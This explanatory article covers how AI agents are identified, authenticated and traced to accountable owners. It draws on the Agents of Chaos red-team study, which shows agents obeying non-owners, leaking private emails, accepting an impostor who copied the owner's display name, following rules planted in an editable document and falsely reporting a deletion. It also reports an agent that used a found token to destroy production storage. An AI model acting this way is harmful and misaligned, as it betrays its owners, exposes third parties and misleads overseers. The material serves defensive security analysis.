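# Identity and Ownership of AI Agents: Authentication and Accountability When Agents Act and Hand On Tasks

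## What it means for an AI agent to have an identity and an owner

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web browser or a payment interface, with limited human supervision. In computer security, an agent's identity is whatever lets other systems distinguish it from other agents and check that it is what it claims to be. Its owner is the person or organisation that is accountable for what it does and can change or stop it. Unlike a person, an agent has no lasting body or legal standing, and it often keeps no memory after a task ends, so it has an identity and an owner only if someone sets them up.

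Agents already make purchases, send email and run code. When one causes harm, investigators have to work out which system acted and under whose authority. The technical schemes for doing so are too new for anyone to judge whether they will work at scale, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

### A hotel booking that goes wrong

Suppose Alice asks a planning agent on her phone to book a hotel room in Lisbon for at most €400. The planner hands the job to another company's booking agent, which calls a payment service, which charges Alice's card €640. Perhaps the planner left out her limit when it passed on the task. Perhaps the booking agent chose a more expensive room, the payment service added a deposit, or a thief copied the booking agent's key and used it to place an order. Alice sees the same line on her card statement in every case.

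Suppose a payment service receives a request labelled "booking-agent". The label is a form of *identification*, a name or number that picks out one agent among others. Anyone can write a label, so the service also needs *authentication*, a check of evidence that the sender is what the label claims. The evidence is a credential, such as a key, a certificate or a token. Many agents carry a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, so the sender may be a thief. In *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute NIST, Fisher and Galluzzo point out that bearer tokens and fixed keys do not prove identity, because any person or program that gets hold of one can present it.

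A better credential, such as a private key that never leaves the booking company's machines, would keep the thief out. The payment service could then identify the caller, but it would still have to determine whether that caller may spend €640 of Alice's money. This second step is *authorization*. Flanagan (2026) observes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software makes a request reveals little about whether a service should grant it. A request can also pass every authorization check when it should be refused. In *Agents Don't Need Your Passport, They Need Your Authority*, McGuinness imagines a finance chief's research agent that is still pulling confidential figures at 2:05 pm, although its job ended at 2:00 when the board approved the presentation. The token is valid and the policy permits the request, but the system has no record that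 the job is over. Alice's permission may have a similar gap. If it covers "charge this card" without specifying an amount, the €640 charge passes every check.

*Attribution* comes afterwards and means establishing which agent, and which person behind it, caused the charge. It often fails even when the action was authorized. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), reports that services commonly log an agent's call on a user's behalf as if the user had made it. If the agents used Alice's login, the record attributes the overcharge to Alice.

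Alice wants *accountability*, which means having someone identifiable whom she or a court can make explain, repair or pay. Even flawless attribution does not guarantee this. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that the person behind an agent may be abroad, dead, penniless or hard to find. Accountability can also survive when the earlier steps fail. The same paper notes that the law can hold a corporation responsible for an employee's wrongdoing when nobody knows which employee did it. Similarly, if the booking company has agreed to take responsibility for every charge its systems make, Alice can get her money back before anyone finds out what went wrong.

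### What the word "agent" picks out

"The booking agent" has so far passed for the name of one thing. At least five things could bear it.

| Candidate | In Alice's case | How long it lasts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained language model behind the booking agent and behind many unrelated products | Until its developer retrains it | Which product was using it |
| Software | The booking program that the company registers with the payment service | Until the company replaces it | Which copy acted |
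| Configured agent | That program with particular instructions, tools and permissions | Until someone edits them | Which run acted |
| Running instance | The one process that handled Alice's task | Often seconds or minutes | For whom it acted |
| Account | The login or key behind the charge | Until someone closes it | Who or what was using it |

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) make most of these distinctions in *AI Identity* and warn that confusing them leads to the wrong remedy. They add delegated identity, which concerns what an agent may do for somebody else. A model, a configured agent or a running process can have a delegated identity.

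The distinction between a piece of software and a running instance of it causes the most practical trouble. OAuth, the standard that lets one program act on a user's account at another service, gives each client program an identifier. Flanagan reports that engineers at a 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, were discussing how imprecisely people had used this identifier, sometimes for a piece of software and sometimes for one running copy. The imprecision rarely mattered for phone apps, but a company's agents may run as many short-lived processes under one registered name. McGuinness objects in *Client Instances Are Actors, Not New Clients* that if a token contains only the name "planner-agent", an investigator cannot learn from it which instance acted, with what key and on whose authority. One draft before the IETF (2026) would separate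 the software from its instances. The registered client becomes the "agent platform", which starts, supervises and ends the instances, and an "agent instance" is a specific session, task execution or runtime with its own identifier.

It matters whether an identity refers to an instance, a program or a model, because agents can be copied. Otsuka and colleagues note that one configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances. Suppose the booking company runs 3,000. If text hidden in a hotel's web page misled only the instance that served Alice, the company needs to find and stop that one, because cancelling the whole program's credential would interrupt 2,999 sound bookings. If a faulty update taught every copy to ignore spending limits, stopping Alice's instance would leave the fault in all the others. And if the underlying model misreads prices, the fix has to come from a developer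 whom neither Alice nor the payment service has ever dealt with. Nobody knows at the start of an inquiry where the fault is, so a record kept at only one of these levels will often be the wrong one.

This is harder when agents are short-lived. Alice reads her statement weeks after the instance that booked her room has ended, and anything nobody recorded at the time is lost. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with a story set in 2030. A man lets an assistant improve his home wifi. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out cheap open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI comes to his door because his network has been using a defence contractor's access point, but the open-source agents no longer exist.

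An agent can start sub-agents to do part of its work. This lengthens the delegation chain, which is the sequence from a principal through one or more agents to the agent that performs the action. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a current model whose makers say it can direct up to 100 sub-agents. Any agent that hands on a task could fail to pass on Alice's €400 limit. The IETF draft therefore also sets rules for recording the chain when one agent starts another.

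The strongest credential for identifying an instance of an agent is a workload identity, a cryptographic identity that an issuer grants to a running program based on evidence of where and how it runs. Otsuka and colleagues write that it authenticates "the container and not the content". The payment service can verify that a genuine booking process is calling, but it cannot tell what that process will do next.

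### Principal, operator and owner

Alice is the booking agent's *principal*, the person on whose behalf it acts. The booking company is its *operator*, since it configures and runs the agent. The company is normally also its *owner*. Alice is not the owner, even though the agent spends her money, because she cannot edit its instructions or switch it off, and few people would expect her to answer for its mistakes.

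The party that runs an AI agent may not be the one that answers for it. A software firm may run an agent for a hotel chain that has agreed to answer for it. An employee may start an agent on a work laptop without telling the employer, or a private person may run one under a pseudonym and never acknowledge it. When agents hand on tasks, it can also be unclear who the principal is, meaning the party an agent acts for. If Alice's planning agent passes a task to a booking agent, the booking agent works for Alice but takes its instructions from the planner, and its operator may regard the planner's company as the customer.

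The literature does not distinguish between these terms. Arbel and colleagues use "principal" for both the people who make AI agents and the people who use them. Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, wants each company that registers an agent to assign a "liable party", the human or team accountable for the agent's behaviour. This covers only half of ownership as defined here, because a manager who is listed in the register but has no access to the controls can be held liable for the agent without being able to stop it.

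### Names without owners, owners without names

An agent can have a stable name or a known owner without having the other. In the easy case, the booking agent has both. A directory links its permanent identifier to a team, so the payment service can look up whom to call about the €640.

A stable name with no owner is common in company systems. Firms create service accounts, which are logins for programs, and Kalyanasundaram describes them as having no designated owner, no expiry date and no link to a responsible party. Every log entry shows the same account name, but the name doesn't identify anyone responsible. In the wifi story, an agent that identifies itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes, and no one claims the agent. Its build number is precise but doesn't show who owns it.

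The reverse problem, where the owner is known but the agent is not, arises when a company lets all its agents use one key. The payment service can complain to the company about a charge, but neither can tell which agent made it. The key reliably identifies the owner only while it stays inside the company. If it leaks, the company has to answer for what outsiders do with it. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, while 21.9% treat each agent as an independent identity.

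Some agents have neither a lasting identity nor a known owner. South describes how the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, relied on open registration, which let any client program sign itself up with a server and receive credentials with no link to a real developer or organisation. A program can register that way, act, discard the credentials and register again. If the booking agent had registered like this, the payment service would have no lasting name to block and Alice would have nobody to ask.

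If an agent has a name but no owner, the payment service can recognise it and refuse it next time, but Alice doesn't get her money back. She can get a refund if the agent has an owner but no name, though the faulty agent may then overcharge the next customer.

### An unclaimed script and an agent that chooses

Ownerless software is much older than AI agents. For example, the booking company might have a script that cancels unpaid reservations at two o'clock every night, written by an employee who left years ago and now claimed by nobody. A booking agent with a certificate and a registered name does far better than this script by the measures above.

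An engineer who finds a script with no owner can still read what it will do. Kalyanasundaram writes that a traditional program performs a fixed function that people can audit, whereas an agent may attempt very different actions from one run to the next while its identity stays the same. The agent's instructions amount to a goal and a set of tools. A script can also do serious damage, but a person wrote its steps in advance. With an unclaimed agent, the engineer has no such steps to read, so the missing owner is a much larger loss, because only the owner knew what the agent was for and when it should stop.

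An agent can also search for and use credentials that nobody gave it. ZITADEL, an identity-software company with an interest in the subject, reports in *AI Agents Don't Need to Break In* that a coding agent ran into a credential mismatch while debugging a test environment in April 2026. The agent searched the local files, found an unrelated token with broad access to the infrastructure provider Railway, and deleted a production storage volume in nine seconds. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access. A post on the security blog Unmitigated Risk argues that such a search looks the same to an outside observer as an attacker's reconnaissance unless there is a delegation, a policy and a log to support it.

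The forgotten script's key still works. If the booking agent found it and used it to cancel a few hundred reservations, the log would show the script's account, and the agent's own identity might not appear at all, however well that identity was managed. An agent's name helps an investigator only for actions the agent takes under that name. According to ZITADEL, Railway itself focused on authority, concluding that the token should never have had such broad access and that customers need a way to undo destructive calls.

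### Two opposing claims

Many security engineers conclude that agents need their own identities. Kalyanasundaram calls it non-negotiable that every agent have a unique identity and a liable owner. Fisher and Galluzzo likewise want agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of whoever operates them. Separate identities make practical sense because they let an administrator give an agent less access than its user has, cut off the agent without locking out the user, and tell the two apart in the logs.

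Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs more than "thin" identity, which ties each act of an AI to a human principal. They also want "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting agents with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the agents themselves. They compare a legal system without thick identity to one that could punish Wal-Mart for an employee's murders but never the employee, who knows his own plans and can prevent the crime by not committing it. Their argument holds only if agents respond to penalties and the penalties fall on the right agent. In their example of twins, if Anna is punished for whatever Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, the punishment does not deter Betty. Whether seventeen copies of one assistant count as one agent or several depends on whether the copies share goals, and Arbel and colleagues concede that observers can only guess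 at this from behaviour. The engineers' case for separate identities does not depend on whether agents respond to penalties or share goals.

The opposing view is that proof of authority and a responsible person are enough. The legal argument for it predates today's agents. Arbel and colleagues quote Jack Balkin, a law professor, for the view that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when machines cause injuries. On the technical side, Flanagan points out that a service can establish that an agent has authority to do something without learning who granted it, and may not need to identify the agent at all; identifiers that services can match across sites would also expose a great deal about the people agents work for. Capability tokens are the fullest version of this approach, since the token itself carries the right to do a specified thing, but the Decentralized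 Identity Foundation's *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale* includes a section on why they are not sufficient alone. McGuinness partly agrees with the opposing view. He argues that an agent needs its user's authority and not the user's identity, but he still wants the agent to appear in audit logs as a distinct party.

Alice's booking shows where the two camps disagree. If the permission had included a €400 limit, the payment service could have refused the charge no matter who presented the permission. Alice needs a company that will pay her back, and neither she nor the payment service needs the agent's name. The booking company has to identify one instance among 3,000, but a private serial number would work as well as a public identity. Outsiders start to need the name when the company cannot be found or denies that the agent was its own.

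## Company agents: borrowed accounts and registered identities

A company is clearly accountable for the agents it runs, but it still has to find out which agent made a change, who set it to work and which copies to stop. How much it can find out depends largely on the account it gave the agent.

Suppose Ben works in accounts payable at a furniture maker, where an agent reads suppliers' emails and updates the payment records. At 14:07 one Tuesday, when Ben says he was in a meeting, a timber supplier's bank details are changed, and the next payment of €90,000 goes to a stranger.

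### Running the agent under Ben's login

The quickest way to set up the agent is to let it use Ben's login. The payment system then records that Ben's account changed the bank details at 14:07 from Ben's laptop. The entry would look the same if Ben had typed the new number, if the agent had copied it from a forged email, or if a thief had used Ben's password. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* adds another possibility, that the agent was doing a legitimate job in an unexpected way.

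Ben's meeting proves nothing, because the agent works while he is away. The agent may have kept its own history on the laptop, but it runs with Ben's permissions, so either of them could probably alter those files.

Security engineers call the missing property *non-repudiation*, which means that a party who took an action cannot later plausibly deny it. In its August 2026 post on credential sharing, NIST calls the loss especially serious for payments and health records. It hurts honest employees too, because Ben cannot show that he didn't make the change. NIST also warns about agents that run on an employee's own machine under the employee's account. These agents can reach everything the employee can, and the company has trouble keeping a central list of them.

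Asking Ben to approve each change helps less than it seems to. If the agent asks too often, he will probably start approving requests out of habit. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send login prompts until the victim taps "allow". In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of iProov, also points out that a password or passkey alone cannot show whether a human or the agent gave the approval. iProov sells face verification, which he proposes as the remedy, but his point holds without it. If the agent can use Ben's login to change a record, it may also be able to use that login to approve the change.

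### Running it under a shared account

The company could instead give the agent a service account called "svc-payables", so that the log separates Ben's work from the agent's. But if a payment-reminder agent and an old reconciliation script use the same account, the log for 14:07 shows only "svc-payables", and any of the three programs could have made the change. Network addresses might distinguish them if they run on different machines, though programs on one cloud platform often share an address.

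The shared account also makes it harder to stop the damage, since a new password would halt all three programs. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop said that disconnecting one machine may not contain an agent that can reach many connected services. They wanted more attention to revoking an agent's credentials. If the agent shares those credentials, revoking them also cuts off the other programs that depend on them.

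When Ben leaves, an agent that uses his login stops once the company closes his account, unless it has also collected its own keys. An agent with a service account doesn't depend on his account, so it keeps editing payment records, and perhaps nobody remaining knows why it exists. Administrators call this an *orphaned agent*, one that still runs after the person responsible for it has left or moved to other work. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) proposes checking whether the security team can name each agent's owner, purpose, accessible systems and retirement date.

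### Registering the agent in Microsoft Entra

Many companies keep their employees' accounts in Microsoft Entra, a directory service. Entra Agent ID extends it to agents. According to Microsoft's preview documentation, a developer first creates an *agent identity blueprint*, a template for one kind of agent, here "invoice agent". The company then uses the blueprint to create an *agent identity* for each agent it wants to tell apart. Each identity has its own identifier, permissions and entries in the sign-in log. An agent that needs a mailbox or a place in a team chat can also have a user account, which Entra pairs with a single agent identity.

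An agent identity has no password or key of its own. The credential belongs to the blueprint, and the agent obtains access in two steps:

1. The service that runs the agent authenticates to Entra as the blueprint and names the agent identity it wants to use. Entra returns a short-lived token.
2. The service presents that token to Entra on behalf of the agent identity. Entra checks that the identity came from that blueprint and issues an access token for the payment system.

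If the agent is working for Ben, the service can add Ben's token to the second request, so that the result refers to both Ben and the agent. This is a form of token exchange, a technique for naming the parties when one hands a task to another.

With this design the company has fewer secrets to protect, but the theft of one can do more damage. Someone who steals the blueprint's credential can request tokens for any agent made from it, and the log will record the thief's actions under that agent's name. Microsoft therefore advises companies to use an identity that its cloud manages automatically and to avoid stored passwords in live systems.

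Microsoft divides responsibility for an agent between two roles. The *owner* is a technical administrator who can change the agent's settings and manage its credentials. The *sponsor* is accountable for the agent's business purpose and decides whether it should continue, but has no technical control over it. Each role covers about half of ownership as defined earlier. This split may suit a large company, where the head of accounts payable knows what the invoice agent is for but should not be editing its permissions. It works only if the owner and sponsor can reach each other quickly.

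When a sponsor leaves the company, Entra transfers the sponsorship to the sponsor's manager. Administrators can also set up automatic emails that warn the manager and any co-sponsors. The agent keeps running, and the register always contains a current employee's name.

The table compares the three arrangements on the Tuesday in question.

| The agent runs under | Log entry at 14:07 | What the investigator still cannot tell | What the administrator can switch off |
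|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's login | Ben | Whether Ben, the agent or a thief acted | Ben and the agent together |
| A shared service account | svc-payables | Which of three programs acted | All three programs |
| Its own registered identity | Invoice agent, acting for Ben | Which copy acted, if several share the identity, and why it made the change | The invoice agent alone |

The last row holds only if nobody still uses the old arrangements. If Ben also gives his password to a second, unregistered agent, an entry with his name becomes ambiguous again. The company has to make registration easier than password sharing, or block the sharing. NIST similarly argues that consumers will keep handing over their passwords unless the secure way is also easy.

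### How a program proves what it is

A program that authenticates as a blueprint needs an initial credential. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for issuing workload identities, so developers don't have to paste keys into configuration files. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, list SPIFFE and SPIRE, software that implements SPIFFE, as one way to identify and authenticate agents.

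The furniture maker would run a central SPIRE server and install a small helper program on each machine. (SPIRE calls the helper an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.) An administrator would then register which programs receive which identity. For example, a program could be identified as "spiffe://furniture.example/invoice-agent" if it runs under a particular system account and from a particular container image, which is a packaged copy of a program and the files it needs.

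*Attestation*, the checking of evidence about where and how a program runs, happens in two stages. First, the helper has to prove to the server which machine it is on. On a cloud platform, it can send a signed document that the cloud provider issues to that machine, and the server verifies the signature. Later, when the invoice agent starts up, it requests an identity from the helper without presenting a password. The helper identifies the calling process through the operating system and looks up its system account, container image and similar facts. If these match the registered description, the agent qualifies for the name.

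The helper then creates a cryptographic key pair and has the server sign a certificate that ties the public key to the name. By default the certificate lasts one hour. The invoice agent receives the certificate and the private key. When it connects to the payment system, it signs part of the opening exchange with the private key. Someone who copied only the certificate could not produce this signature, so the certificate is not a bearer token.

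About halfway through the hour, the helper fetches a new certificate with a new key, a process called *rotation*. A thief who manages to copy both the key and the certificate can use them only until the certificate expires, whereas a key in a configuration file works until someone cancels it. If the administrator deletes the registered description, the helper cannot renew the certificate and the agent loses its identity within the hour.

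### What the certificate leaves unproved

A valid certificate is good evidence that a program matching the registered description, on a machine the company recognises, holds the private key. This evidence is unreliable if an attacker controls the machine's operating system, because the attacker can then give the helper false answers. If twenty copies of the invoice agent match one description, all twenty get the same name. Their certificates have different serial numbers, but an investigator can use these to tell the copies apart only if the payment system stored them along with the name.

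The certificate also doesn't cover what the agent has read. Suppose the forged email told the agent that the timber supplier had changed banks. Reading the email would not have changed the program or its container image, so the helper would still have renewed the certificate. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an inbox is both something an agent has permission to read and a source of hostile instructions. The language model behind the agent may also run on another company's servers, where the furniture maker's helper cannot inspect it.

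Attestation can detect changes to the agent's standing instructions if they are part of the container image and the registered description specifies that exact image. But it doesn't check whether the instructions are sensible, so a registered instruction such as "update bank details whenever a supplier asks" would pass every time. It also doesn't check what the agent intends to do next.

Surapani and colleagues therefore want a system to decide on each tool call separately, considering whose authority the agent is using and for what task. In Ben's case, a rule requiring someone to phone the supplier before changing its bank details would probably have saved the €90,000, whichever account the agent used. Registration helps afterwards, when the company has to clear Ben and stop the right program.

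### How many companies can trace an agent to a person

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals for *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). It found that 28% of organisations could trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor in every cloud platform, data centre and test system where their agents run. The other 72% may still be able to trace some agents' actions. For example, they would include a bank that can trace every agent in its live systems but not those in one test system.

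In a second survey by the Alliance the same year, more than two-thirds of respondents said their organisation could not clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. This is much the same problem as the one with Ben's login.

Companies that sell identity products for software backed both surveys, Strata Identity the first and Aembit the second. The answers also reflect only what staff believe about their own systems, and nobody checked them by picking an action from a log and asking for the person behind it. Staff who have never tried this may well overestimate how often it would work. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorization and were similarly pessimistic. They found few documented deployments in which someone could reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated, and contest it afterwards.

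### NIST's project and the agents it left out

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. In February 2026 it proposed doing this for agent identity. In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked for comments on basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity data should last only as long as a task, and how to tie what an agent does back to a human's authorization. They suggested testing three settings inside organisations: office work, security analysis and software development.

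The paper excluded "external agents from untrusted sources" from the initial effort. Booth and colleagues chose company uses because an organisation has more control over its own agents and can see more of what they do. This is a reasonable place to start, but it leaves out the agents for which it is hardest to hold anyone responsible. Even after registering its own invoice agent, the furniture maker cannot register an unknown agent that emails it a forged change of bank details. In its response, as Beaudet and Rufrano describe it, the trade group The Digital Chamber asked NIST to include consumer and government agents as well.

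NIST received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update. The August post on credential sharing drew on them. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* announces NIST's summary of the comments and a switch from fixed comment periods to rolling feedback. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies have had to use for AI since a September 2026 executive order.) Ryan Galluzzo of NIST told a conference that respondents disagreed about whether agents need new standards or extensions of existing ones, and that more of them preferred extensions. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

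The project's scope has since widened, and Galluzzo said it would also look at consumer-facing uses. On 27 October NIST published ten principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they cover both company and consumer uses and will guide demonstrations of each. Under the principles, every agent should have an identity that is separate from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST concedes that current standards and products do not yet fully meet all ten.

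Adding consumers differs from adding untrusted outsiders because a shopper's agent may come from a well-known provider that can vouch for it, whereas the sender of the forged email has good reason to stay unknown. Neither of Biometric Update's articles mentions a decision to bring such agents into the project.

The principle that an agent should be traceable to whoever launched it is also not enough inside companies, because that employee may have left years ago. The company then needs the name of whoever is responsible now.

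### One sponsor for three hundred agents

A register can contain a current name for every agent and still give the company very little information. Forrest said at the same conference that some people already have more than a hundred agents working for them. If the head of accounts payable sponsors 300 agents and spends ten minutes reviewing each one every quarter, the reviews take 50 hours, more than a full working week. She will probably approve most of the agents without checking them, much as an overloaded user taps "allow" on permission requests.

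Automatic transfer can make this worse. If she resigns, her manager becomes the sponsor of 300 agents, and he may never have heard of any of them. The agents are effectively orphaned, but they no longer show up in a search for agents without a sponsor. The company could still truthfully say in a survey that it can trace every agent to a human sponsor.

The number of different kinds of agents matters more than the total number. If the 300 are copies of one invoice agent with the same instructions and permissions, the sponsor has to understand only one configuration, and her technical colleague can stop them all from getting new tokens by disabling their blueprint. She cannot seriously answer for 300 agents with different tools and purposes. A company that wants to limit a sponsor's load should count the distinct configurations assigned to her.

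Even a distracted sponsor helps on the Tuesday of the fraud, because the investigator can call her to ask whether the agent was supposed to change bank details at all. If she has no idea what the agent is, the investigator learns that within minutes and can have it stopped. She may not owe anyone compensation, since being listed in a directory as the sponsor doesn't settle legal liability, but the company loses less time.

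Expiry dates are the most promising way to strengthen the sponsor's role. Help Net Security recommends that temporary agents expire automatically and that long-lived ones regularly justify their access. Entra supports a version of this by letting a company grant an agent access for a fixed period and notifying the sponsor before the period ends. If the sponsor does nothing, the access lapses, whereas a permanent grant would let a neglected agent keep running.

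The drawback is that the invoice agent may lose its access while its sponsor is on holiday, and suppliers will complain. After one or two incidents like this, a busy department will be tempted to renew everything in bulk. An auditor can check the renewal history for this. If a sponsor has renewed all 300 agents within a few minutes every quarter, she almost certainly hasn't reviewed them.

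## The Agents of Chaos experiment: agents that could not recognise their owners

Colleagues can use a directory entry to find an agent's sponsor, but the agent still needs a way to determine whose messages to obey. An agent that reads email and chat receives messages from many people, and if it cannot distinguish its owner from the others, any of them may be able to use the owner's authority. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave in this situation.

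### Six agents and twenty researchers

The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to chat, email, files and scheduled tasks. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5. They shared a server on the chat service Discord with a researcher called Chris, who owned Ash. Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and belonged to another researcher, Andy, on a second Discord server. The agents had email accounts, and each had its own virtual machine that ran day and night. They could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

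The paper defines an owner as the person who sets up an agent, administers the machine it runs on and can change or withdraw its permissions. Anyone without administrative authority over the agent is a "non-owner". The definition of an owner covers control, but the paper leaves open who must answer for damage.

The agents learned who their owners were from text files. When OpenClaw first starts, it holds a short setup conversation and saves the user's name and preferences in a file. Other files contain the agent's name, character and operating instructions. The software includes all these files in the model's input on every turn. The agent can edit any of them, including the one that describes its owner.

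Shapira and colleagues counted a model's mistake only if it affected users' safety or security, so ordinary factual errors did not qualify. They treated one clear instance as enough to establish a vulnerability. They report at least ten significant security breaches.

### Obeying people who were plainly not the owner

Natalie Shapira asked the agents Doug and Mira to list files, transfer data and run commands on Andy's machines. She did not pretend to be Andy, and he took no part. The agents did most of what she asked and refused mainly when a request looked suspicious. Doug refused when another researcher, Aditya, asked it to arrange a meeting with Andy, but gave away Andy's private email address while doing so.

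Aditya got more information from Ash. He complained that his emails to Ash had gone missing, said he was running out of time, and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash sent him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine emails unrelated to him.

Ash had good evidence of who Aditya was. It could see his Discord username and had correctly picked out the four emails he had sent. A few minutes later, it released the other emails because of his story about colleagues and a deadline. Identification had worked but authorization was missing, so a stronger credential for Aditya would have made no difference.

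The researchers gave Jarvis a fictional owner, Danny, and planted his social security number, bank details and medical information in the mailbox. Jarvis refused when a non-owner asked for the social security number, but disclosed it when he asked for the email that contained it. The man had mentioned Danny's name when introducing himself, which any acquaintance could do. Jarvis seems to have reacted to how sensitive the request sounded, without considering whether this person should be reading Danny's mail.

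The most destructive request of this kind came from Natalie, who had sent Ash a fictional password and wanted the email deleted. Ash had no tool for deleting an email, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup and did so after she confirmed. Chris had to reinstall the setup. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, although Ash had claimed the password was gone.

The researchers knew who had done what, because they had the logs and knew everyone involved, but they could not settle who was at fault. Candidates included Natalie, Chris (who had set no access controls), OpenClaw's developers and the company that trained the model. Ash's false claim also shows why an audit record should come from the system that carries out an action. An investigator who relied on Ash's own account would have believed that the email no longer existed.

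### A stranger taken for the owner

The agents did give their owners' instructions special weight. A researcher, angry that Ash had published his name, pressed it into promising to leave the Discord server. More than an hour later Ash's owner, Chris, told it that it could stay, and Ash agreed at once. Letting the owner overrule everyone else is a useful safeguard, but it gives the same power to any impostor the agent accepts as the owner.

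After Ash refused to give out information about other users and referred such requests to Chris, one non-owner changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and asked again. Ash noticed the deception because each Discord account has a permanent user number separate from its display name.

The impostor then contacted Ash under the same name in a new private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or its own earlier suspicions. Ash accepted the impostor as Chris based on the display name and the tone of the messages. On the impostor's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, character and tool settings, changed its name and reassigned administrative access. Several researchers had previously tried and failed to impersonate the owner, but a real attacker can also keep trying until one attempt works.

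After the two weeks, Natalie used the same impersonation to tell Ash that a man was threatening Chris and others. She asked it to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its contacts, and within minutes several participants were asking Natalie about the message. The email did come from Ash's account, so a recipient who authenticated the sender would still have been wrong about who was behind it.

### What the model believes and what the system checks

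A language model receives its instructions, chat messages and emails as text in one sequence, so "Your owner is Chris" in a setup file and "I'm Chris" in a message reach it in the same form. The model may give the setup file more weight, but it cannot independently check either statement. Shapira and colleagues therefore describe ownership in OpenClaw as merely declared. Authenticating an owner requires something outside the model to check evidence of who sent a message.

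Suppose Chris's Discord account has the number 4417 and the impostor's has the number 9032. Both people ask Ash to delete its files.

| Sender | Display name, which the sender chooses | User number, which Discord attaches | Result if Ash goes by the name | Result if software checks for 4417 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris | Chris | 4417 | Accepts | Allows |
| Impostor | Chris | 9032 | Accepts | Blocks |

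Discord attaches the number after the user has logged in, and the sender cannot edit it, so it is evidence of which account sent the message.

Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's number to the agent's instructions as a partial remedy. Ash could then have compared the numbers even in a new channel. But the comparison would still depend on the model, which might skip it if the message sounded urgent enough. The number would also sit in a file that Ash can edit, so someone could persuade Ash to replace it with their own number, and Ash would then treat them as its owner.

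It is safer for the surrounding software to make the comparison. OpenClaw's gateway, a program that passes messages between the chat service and the model, could store Chris's number where the agent cannot change it. When a message came from any other number, the gateway could withhold the tools for deleting files and changing settings until Ash had finished responding. Ash would then be unable to delete anything, even if an impostor convinced it.

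This check recognises only the account, so someone who had broken into Chris's account would pass it. It also works only on Discord, so the agent would need a different check for email. Shapira and colleagues expect stable identifiers to become harder to find as agents work across more services.

Agents of Chaos also argues that an authentication layer would not solve a deeper problem, which is that the model cannot reliably separate instructions from the material it is reading. A request from the real Chris could still lead Ash to a stranger's instructions, much as the forged email reached the invoice agent. This is a convincing argument against relying on the sender's identity alone, but a much weaker one against limits on the tools themselves, such as the capability tokens mentioned earlier, because those limits apply whatever the model has read.

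### Agents dealing with other agents

After a non-owner asked Ash to compare notes with Flux on Discord, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux. The messages correctly carried Flux's own user number, but Flux took this as a sign that another copy of it was running. It posted its source code in the channel to compare itself with the supposed copy. The confusion lasted about six minutes. Flux could have told whether a second copy was running only if each running instance had its own identifier.

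Ash also followed instructions from a document that a non-owner could edit. The non-owner, Negev, persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory. Negev later added rules to the document, and Ash followed them, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from the server. Ash had evidence of where the rules were stored but did not check who had changed them. It also sent the link to Jarvis unprompted, which gave Negev a possible way to influence a second agent.

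Doug and Mira used the same kind of trust to protect themselves. Natalie had asked each of them separately to move a file, and Doug refused but Mira complied. When they later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the requests followed a pattern. Mira agreed to stop complying and asked Andy for guidance. The warning was sensible, but Mira had accepted Doug's judgement of Natalie, and a false warning from another agent might have spread the same way.

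Doug and Mira ran on the same model, had the same owner and received much the same request, yet responded in opposite ways. If the software had enforced an access rule, the outcome would have been the same for both.

### Attacks the agents resisted

Another researcher, Gabriele, emailed Doug and Mira from his own address and claimed to be Andy. He said an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents refused to believe him. When he offered other proof of his identity, Doug objected that the sender controlled the methods he was proposing.

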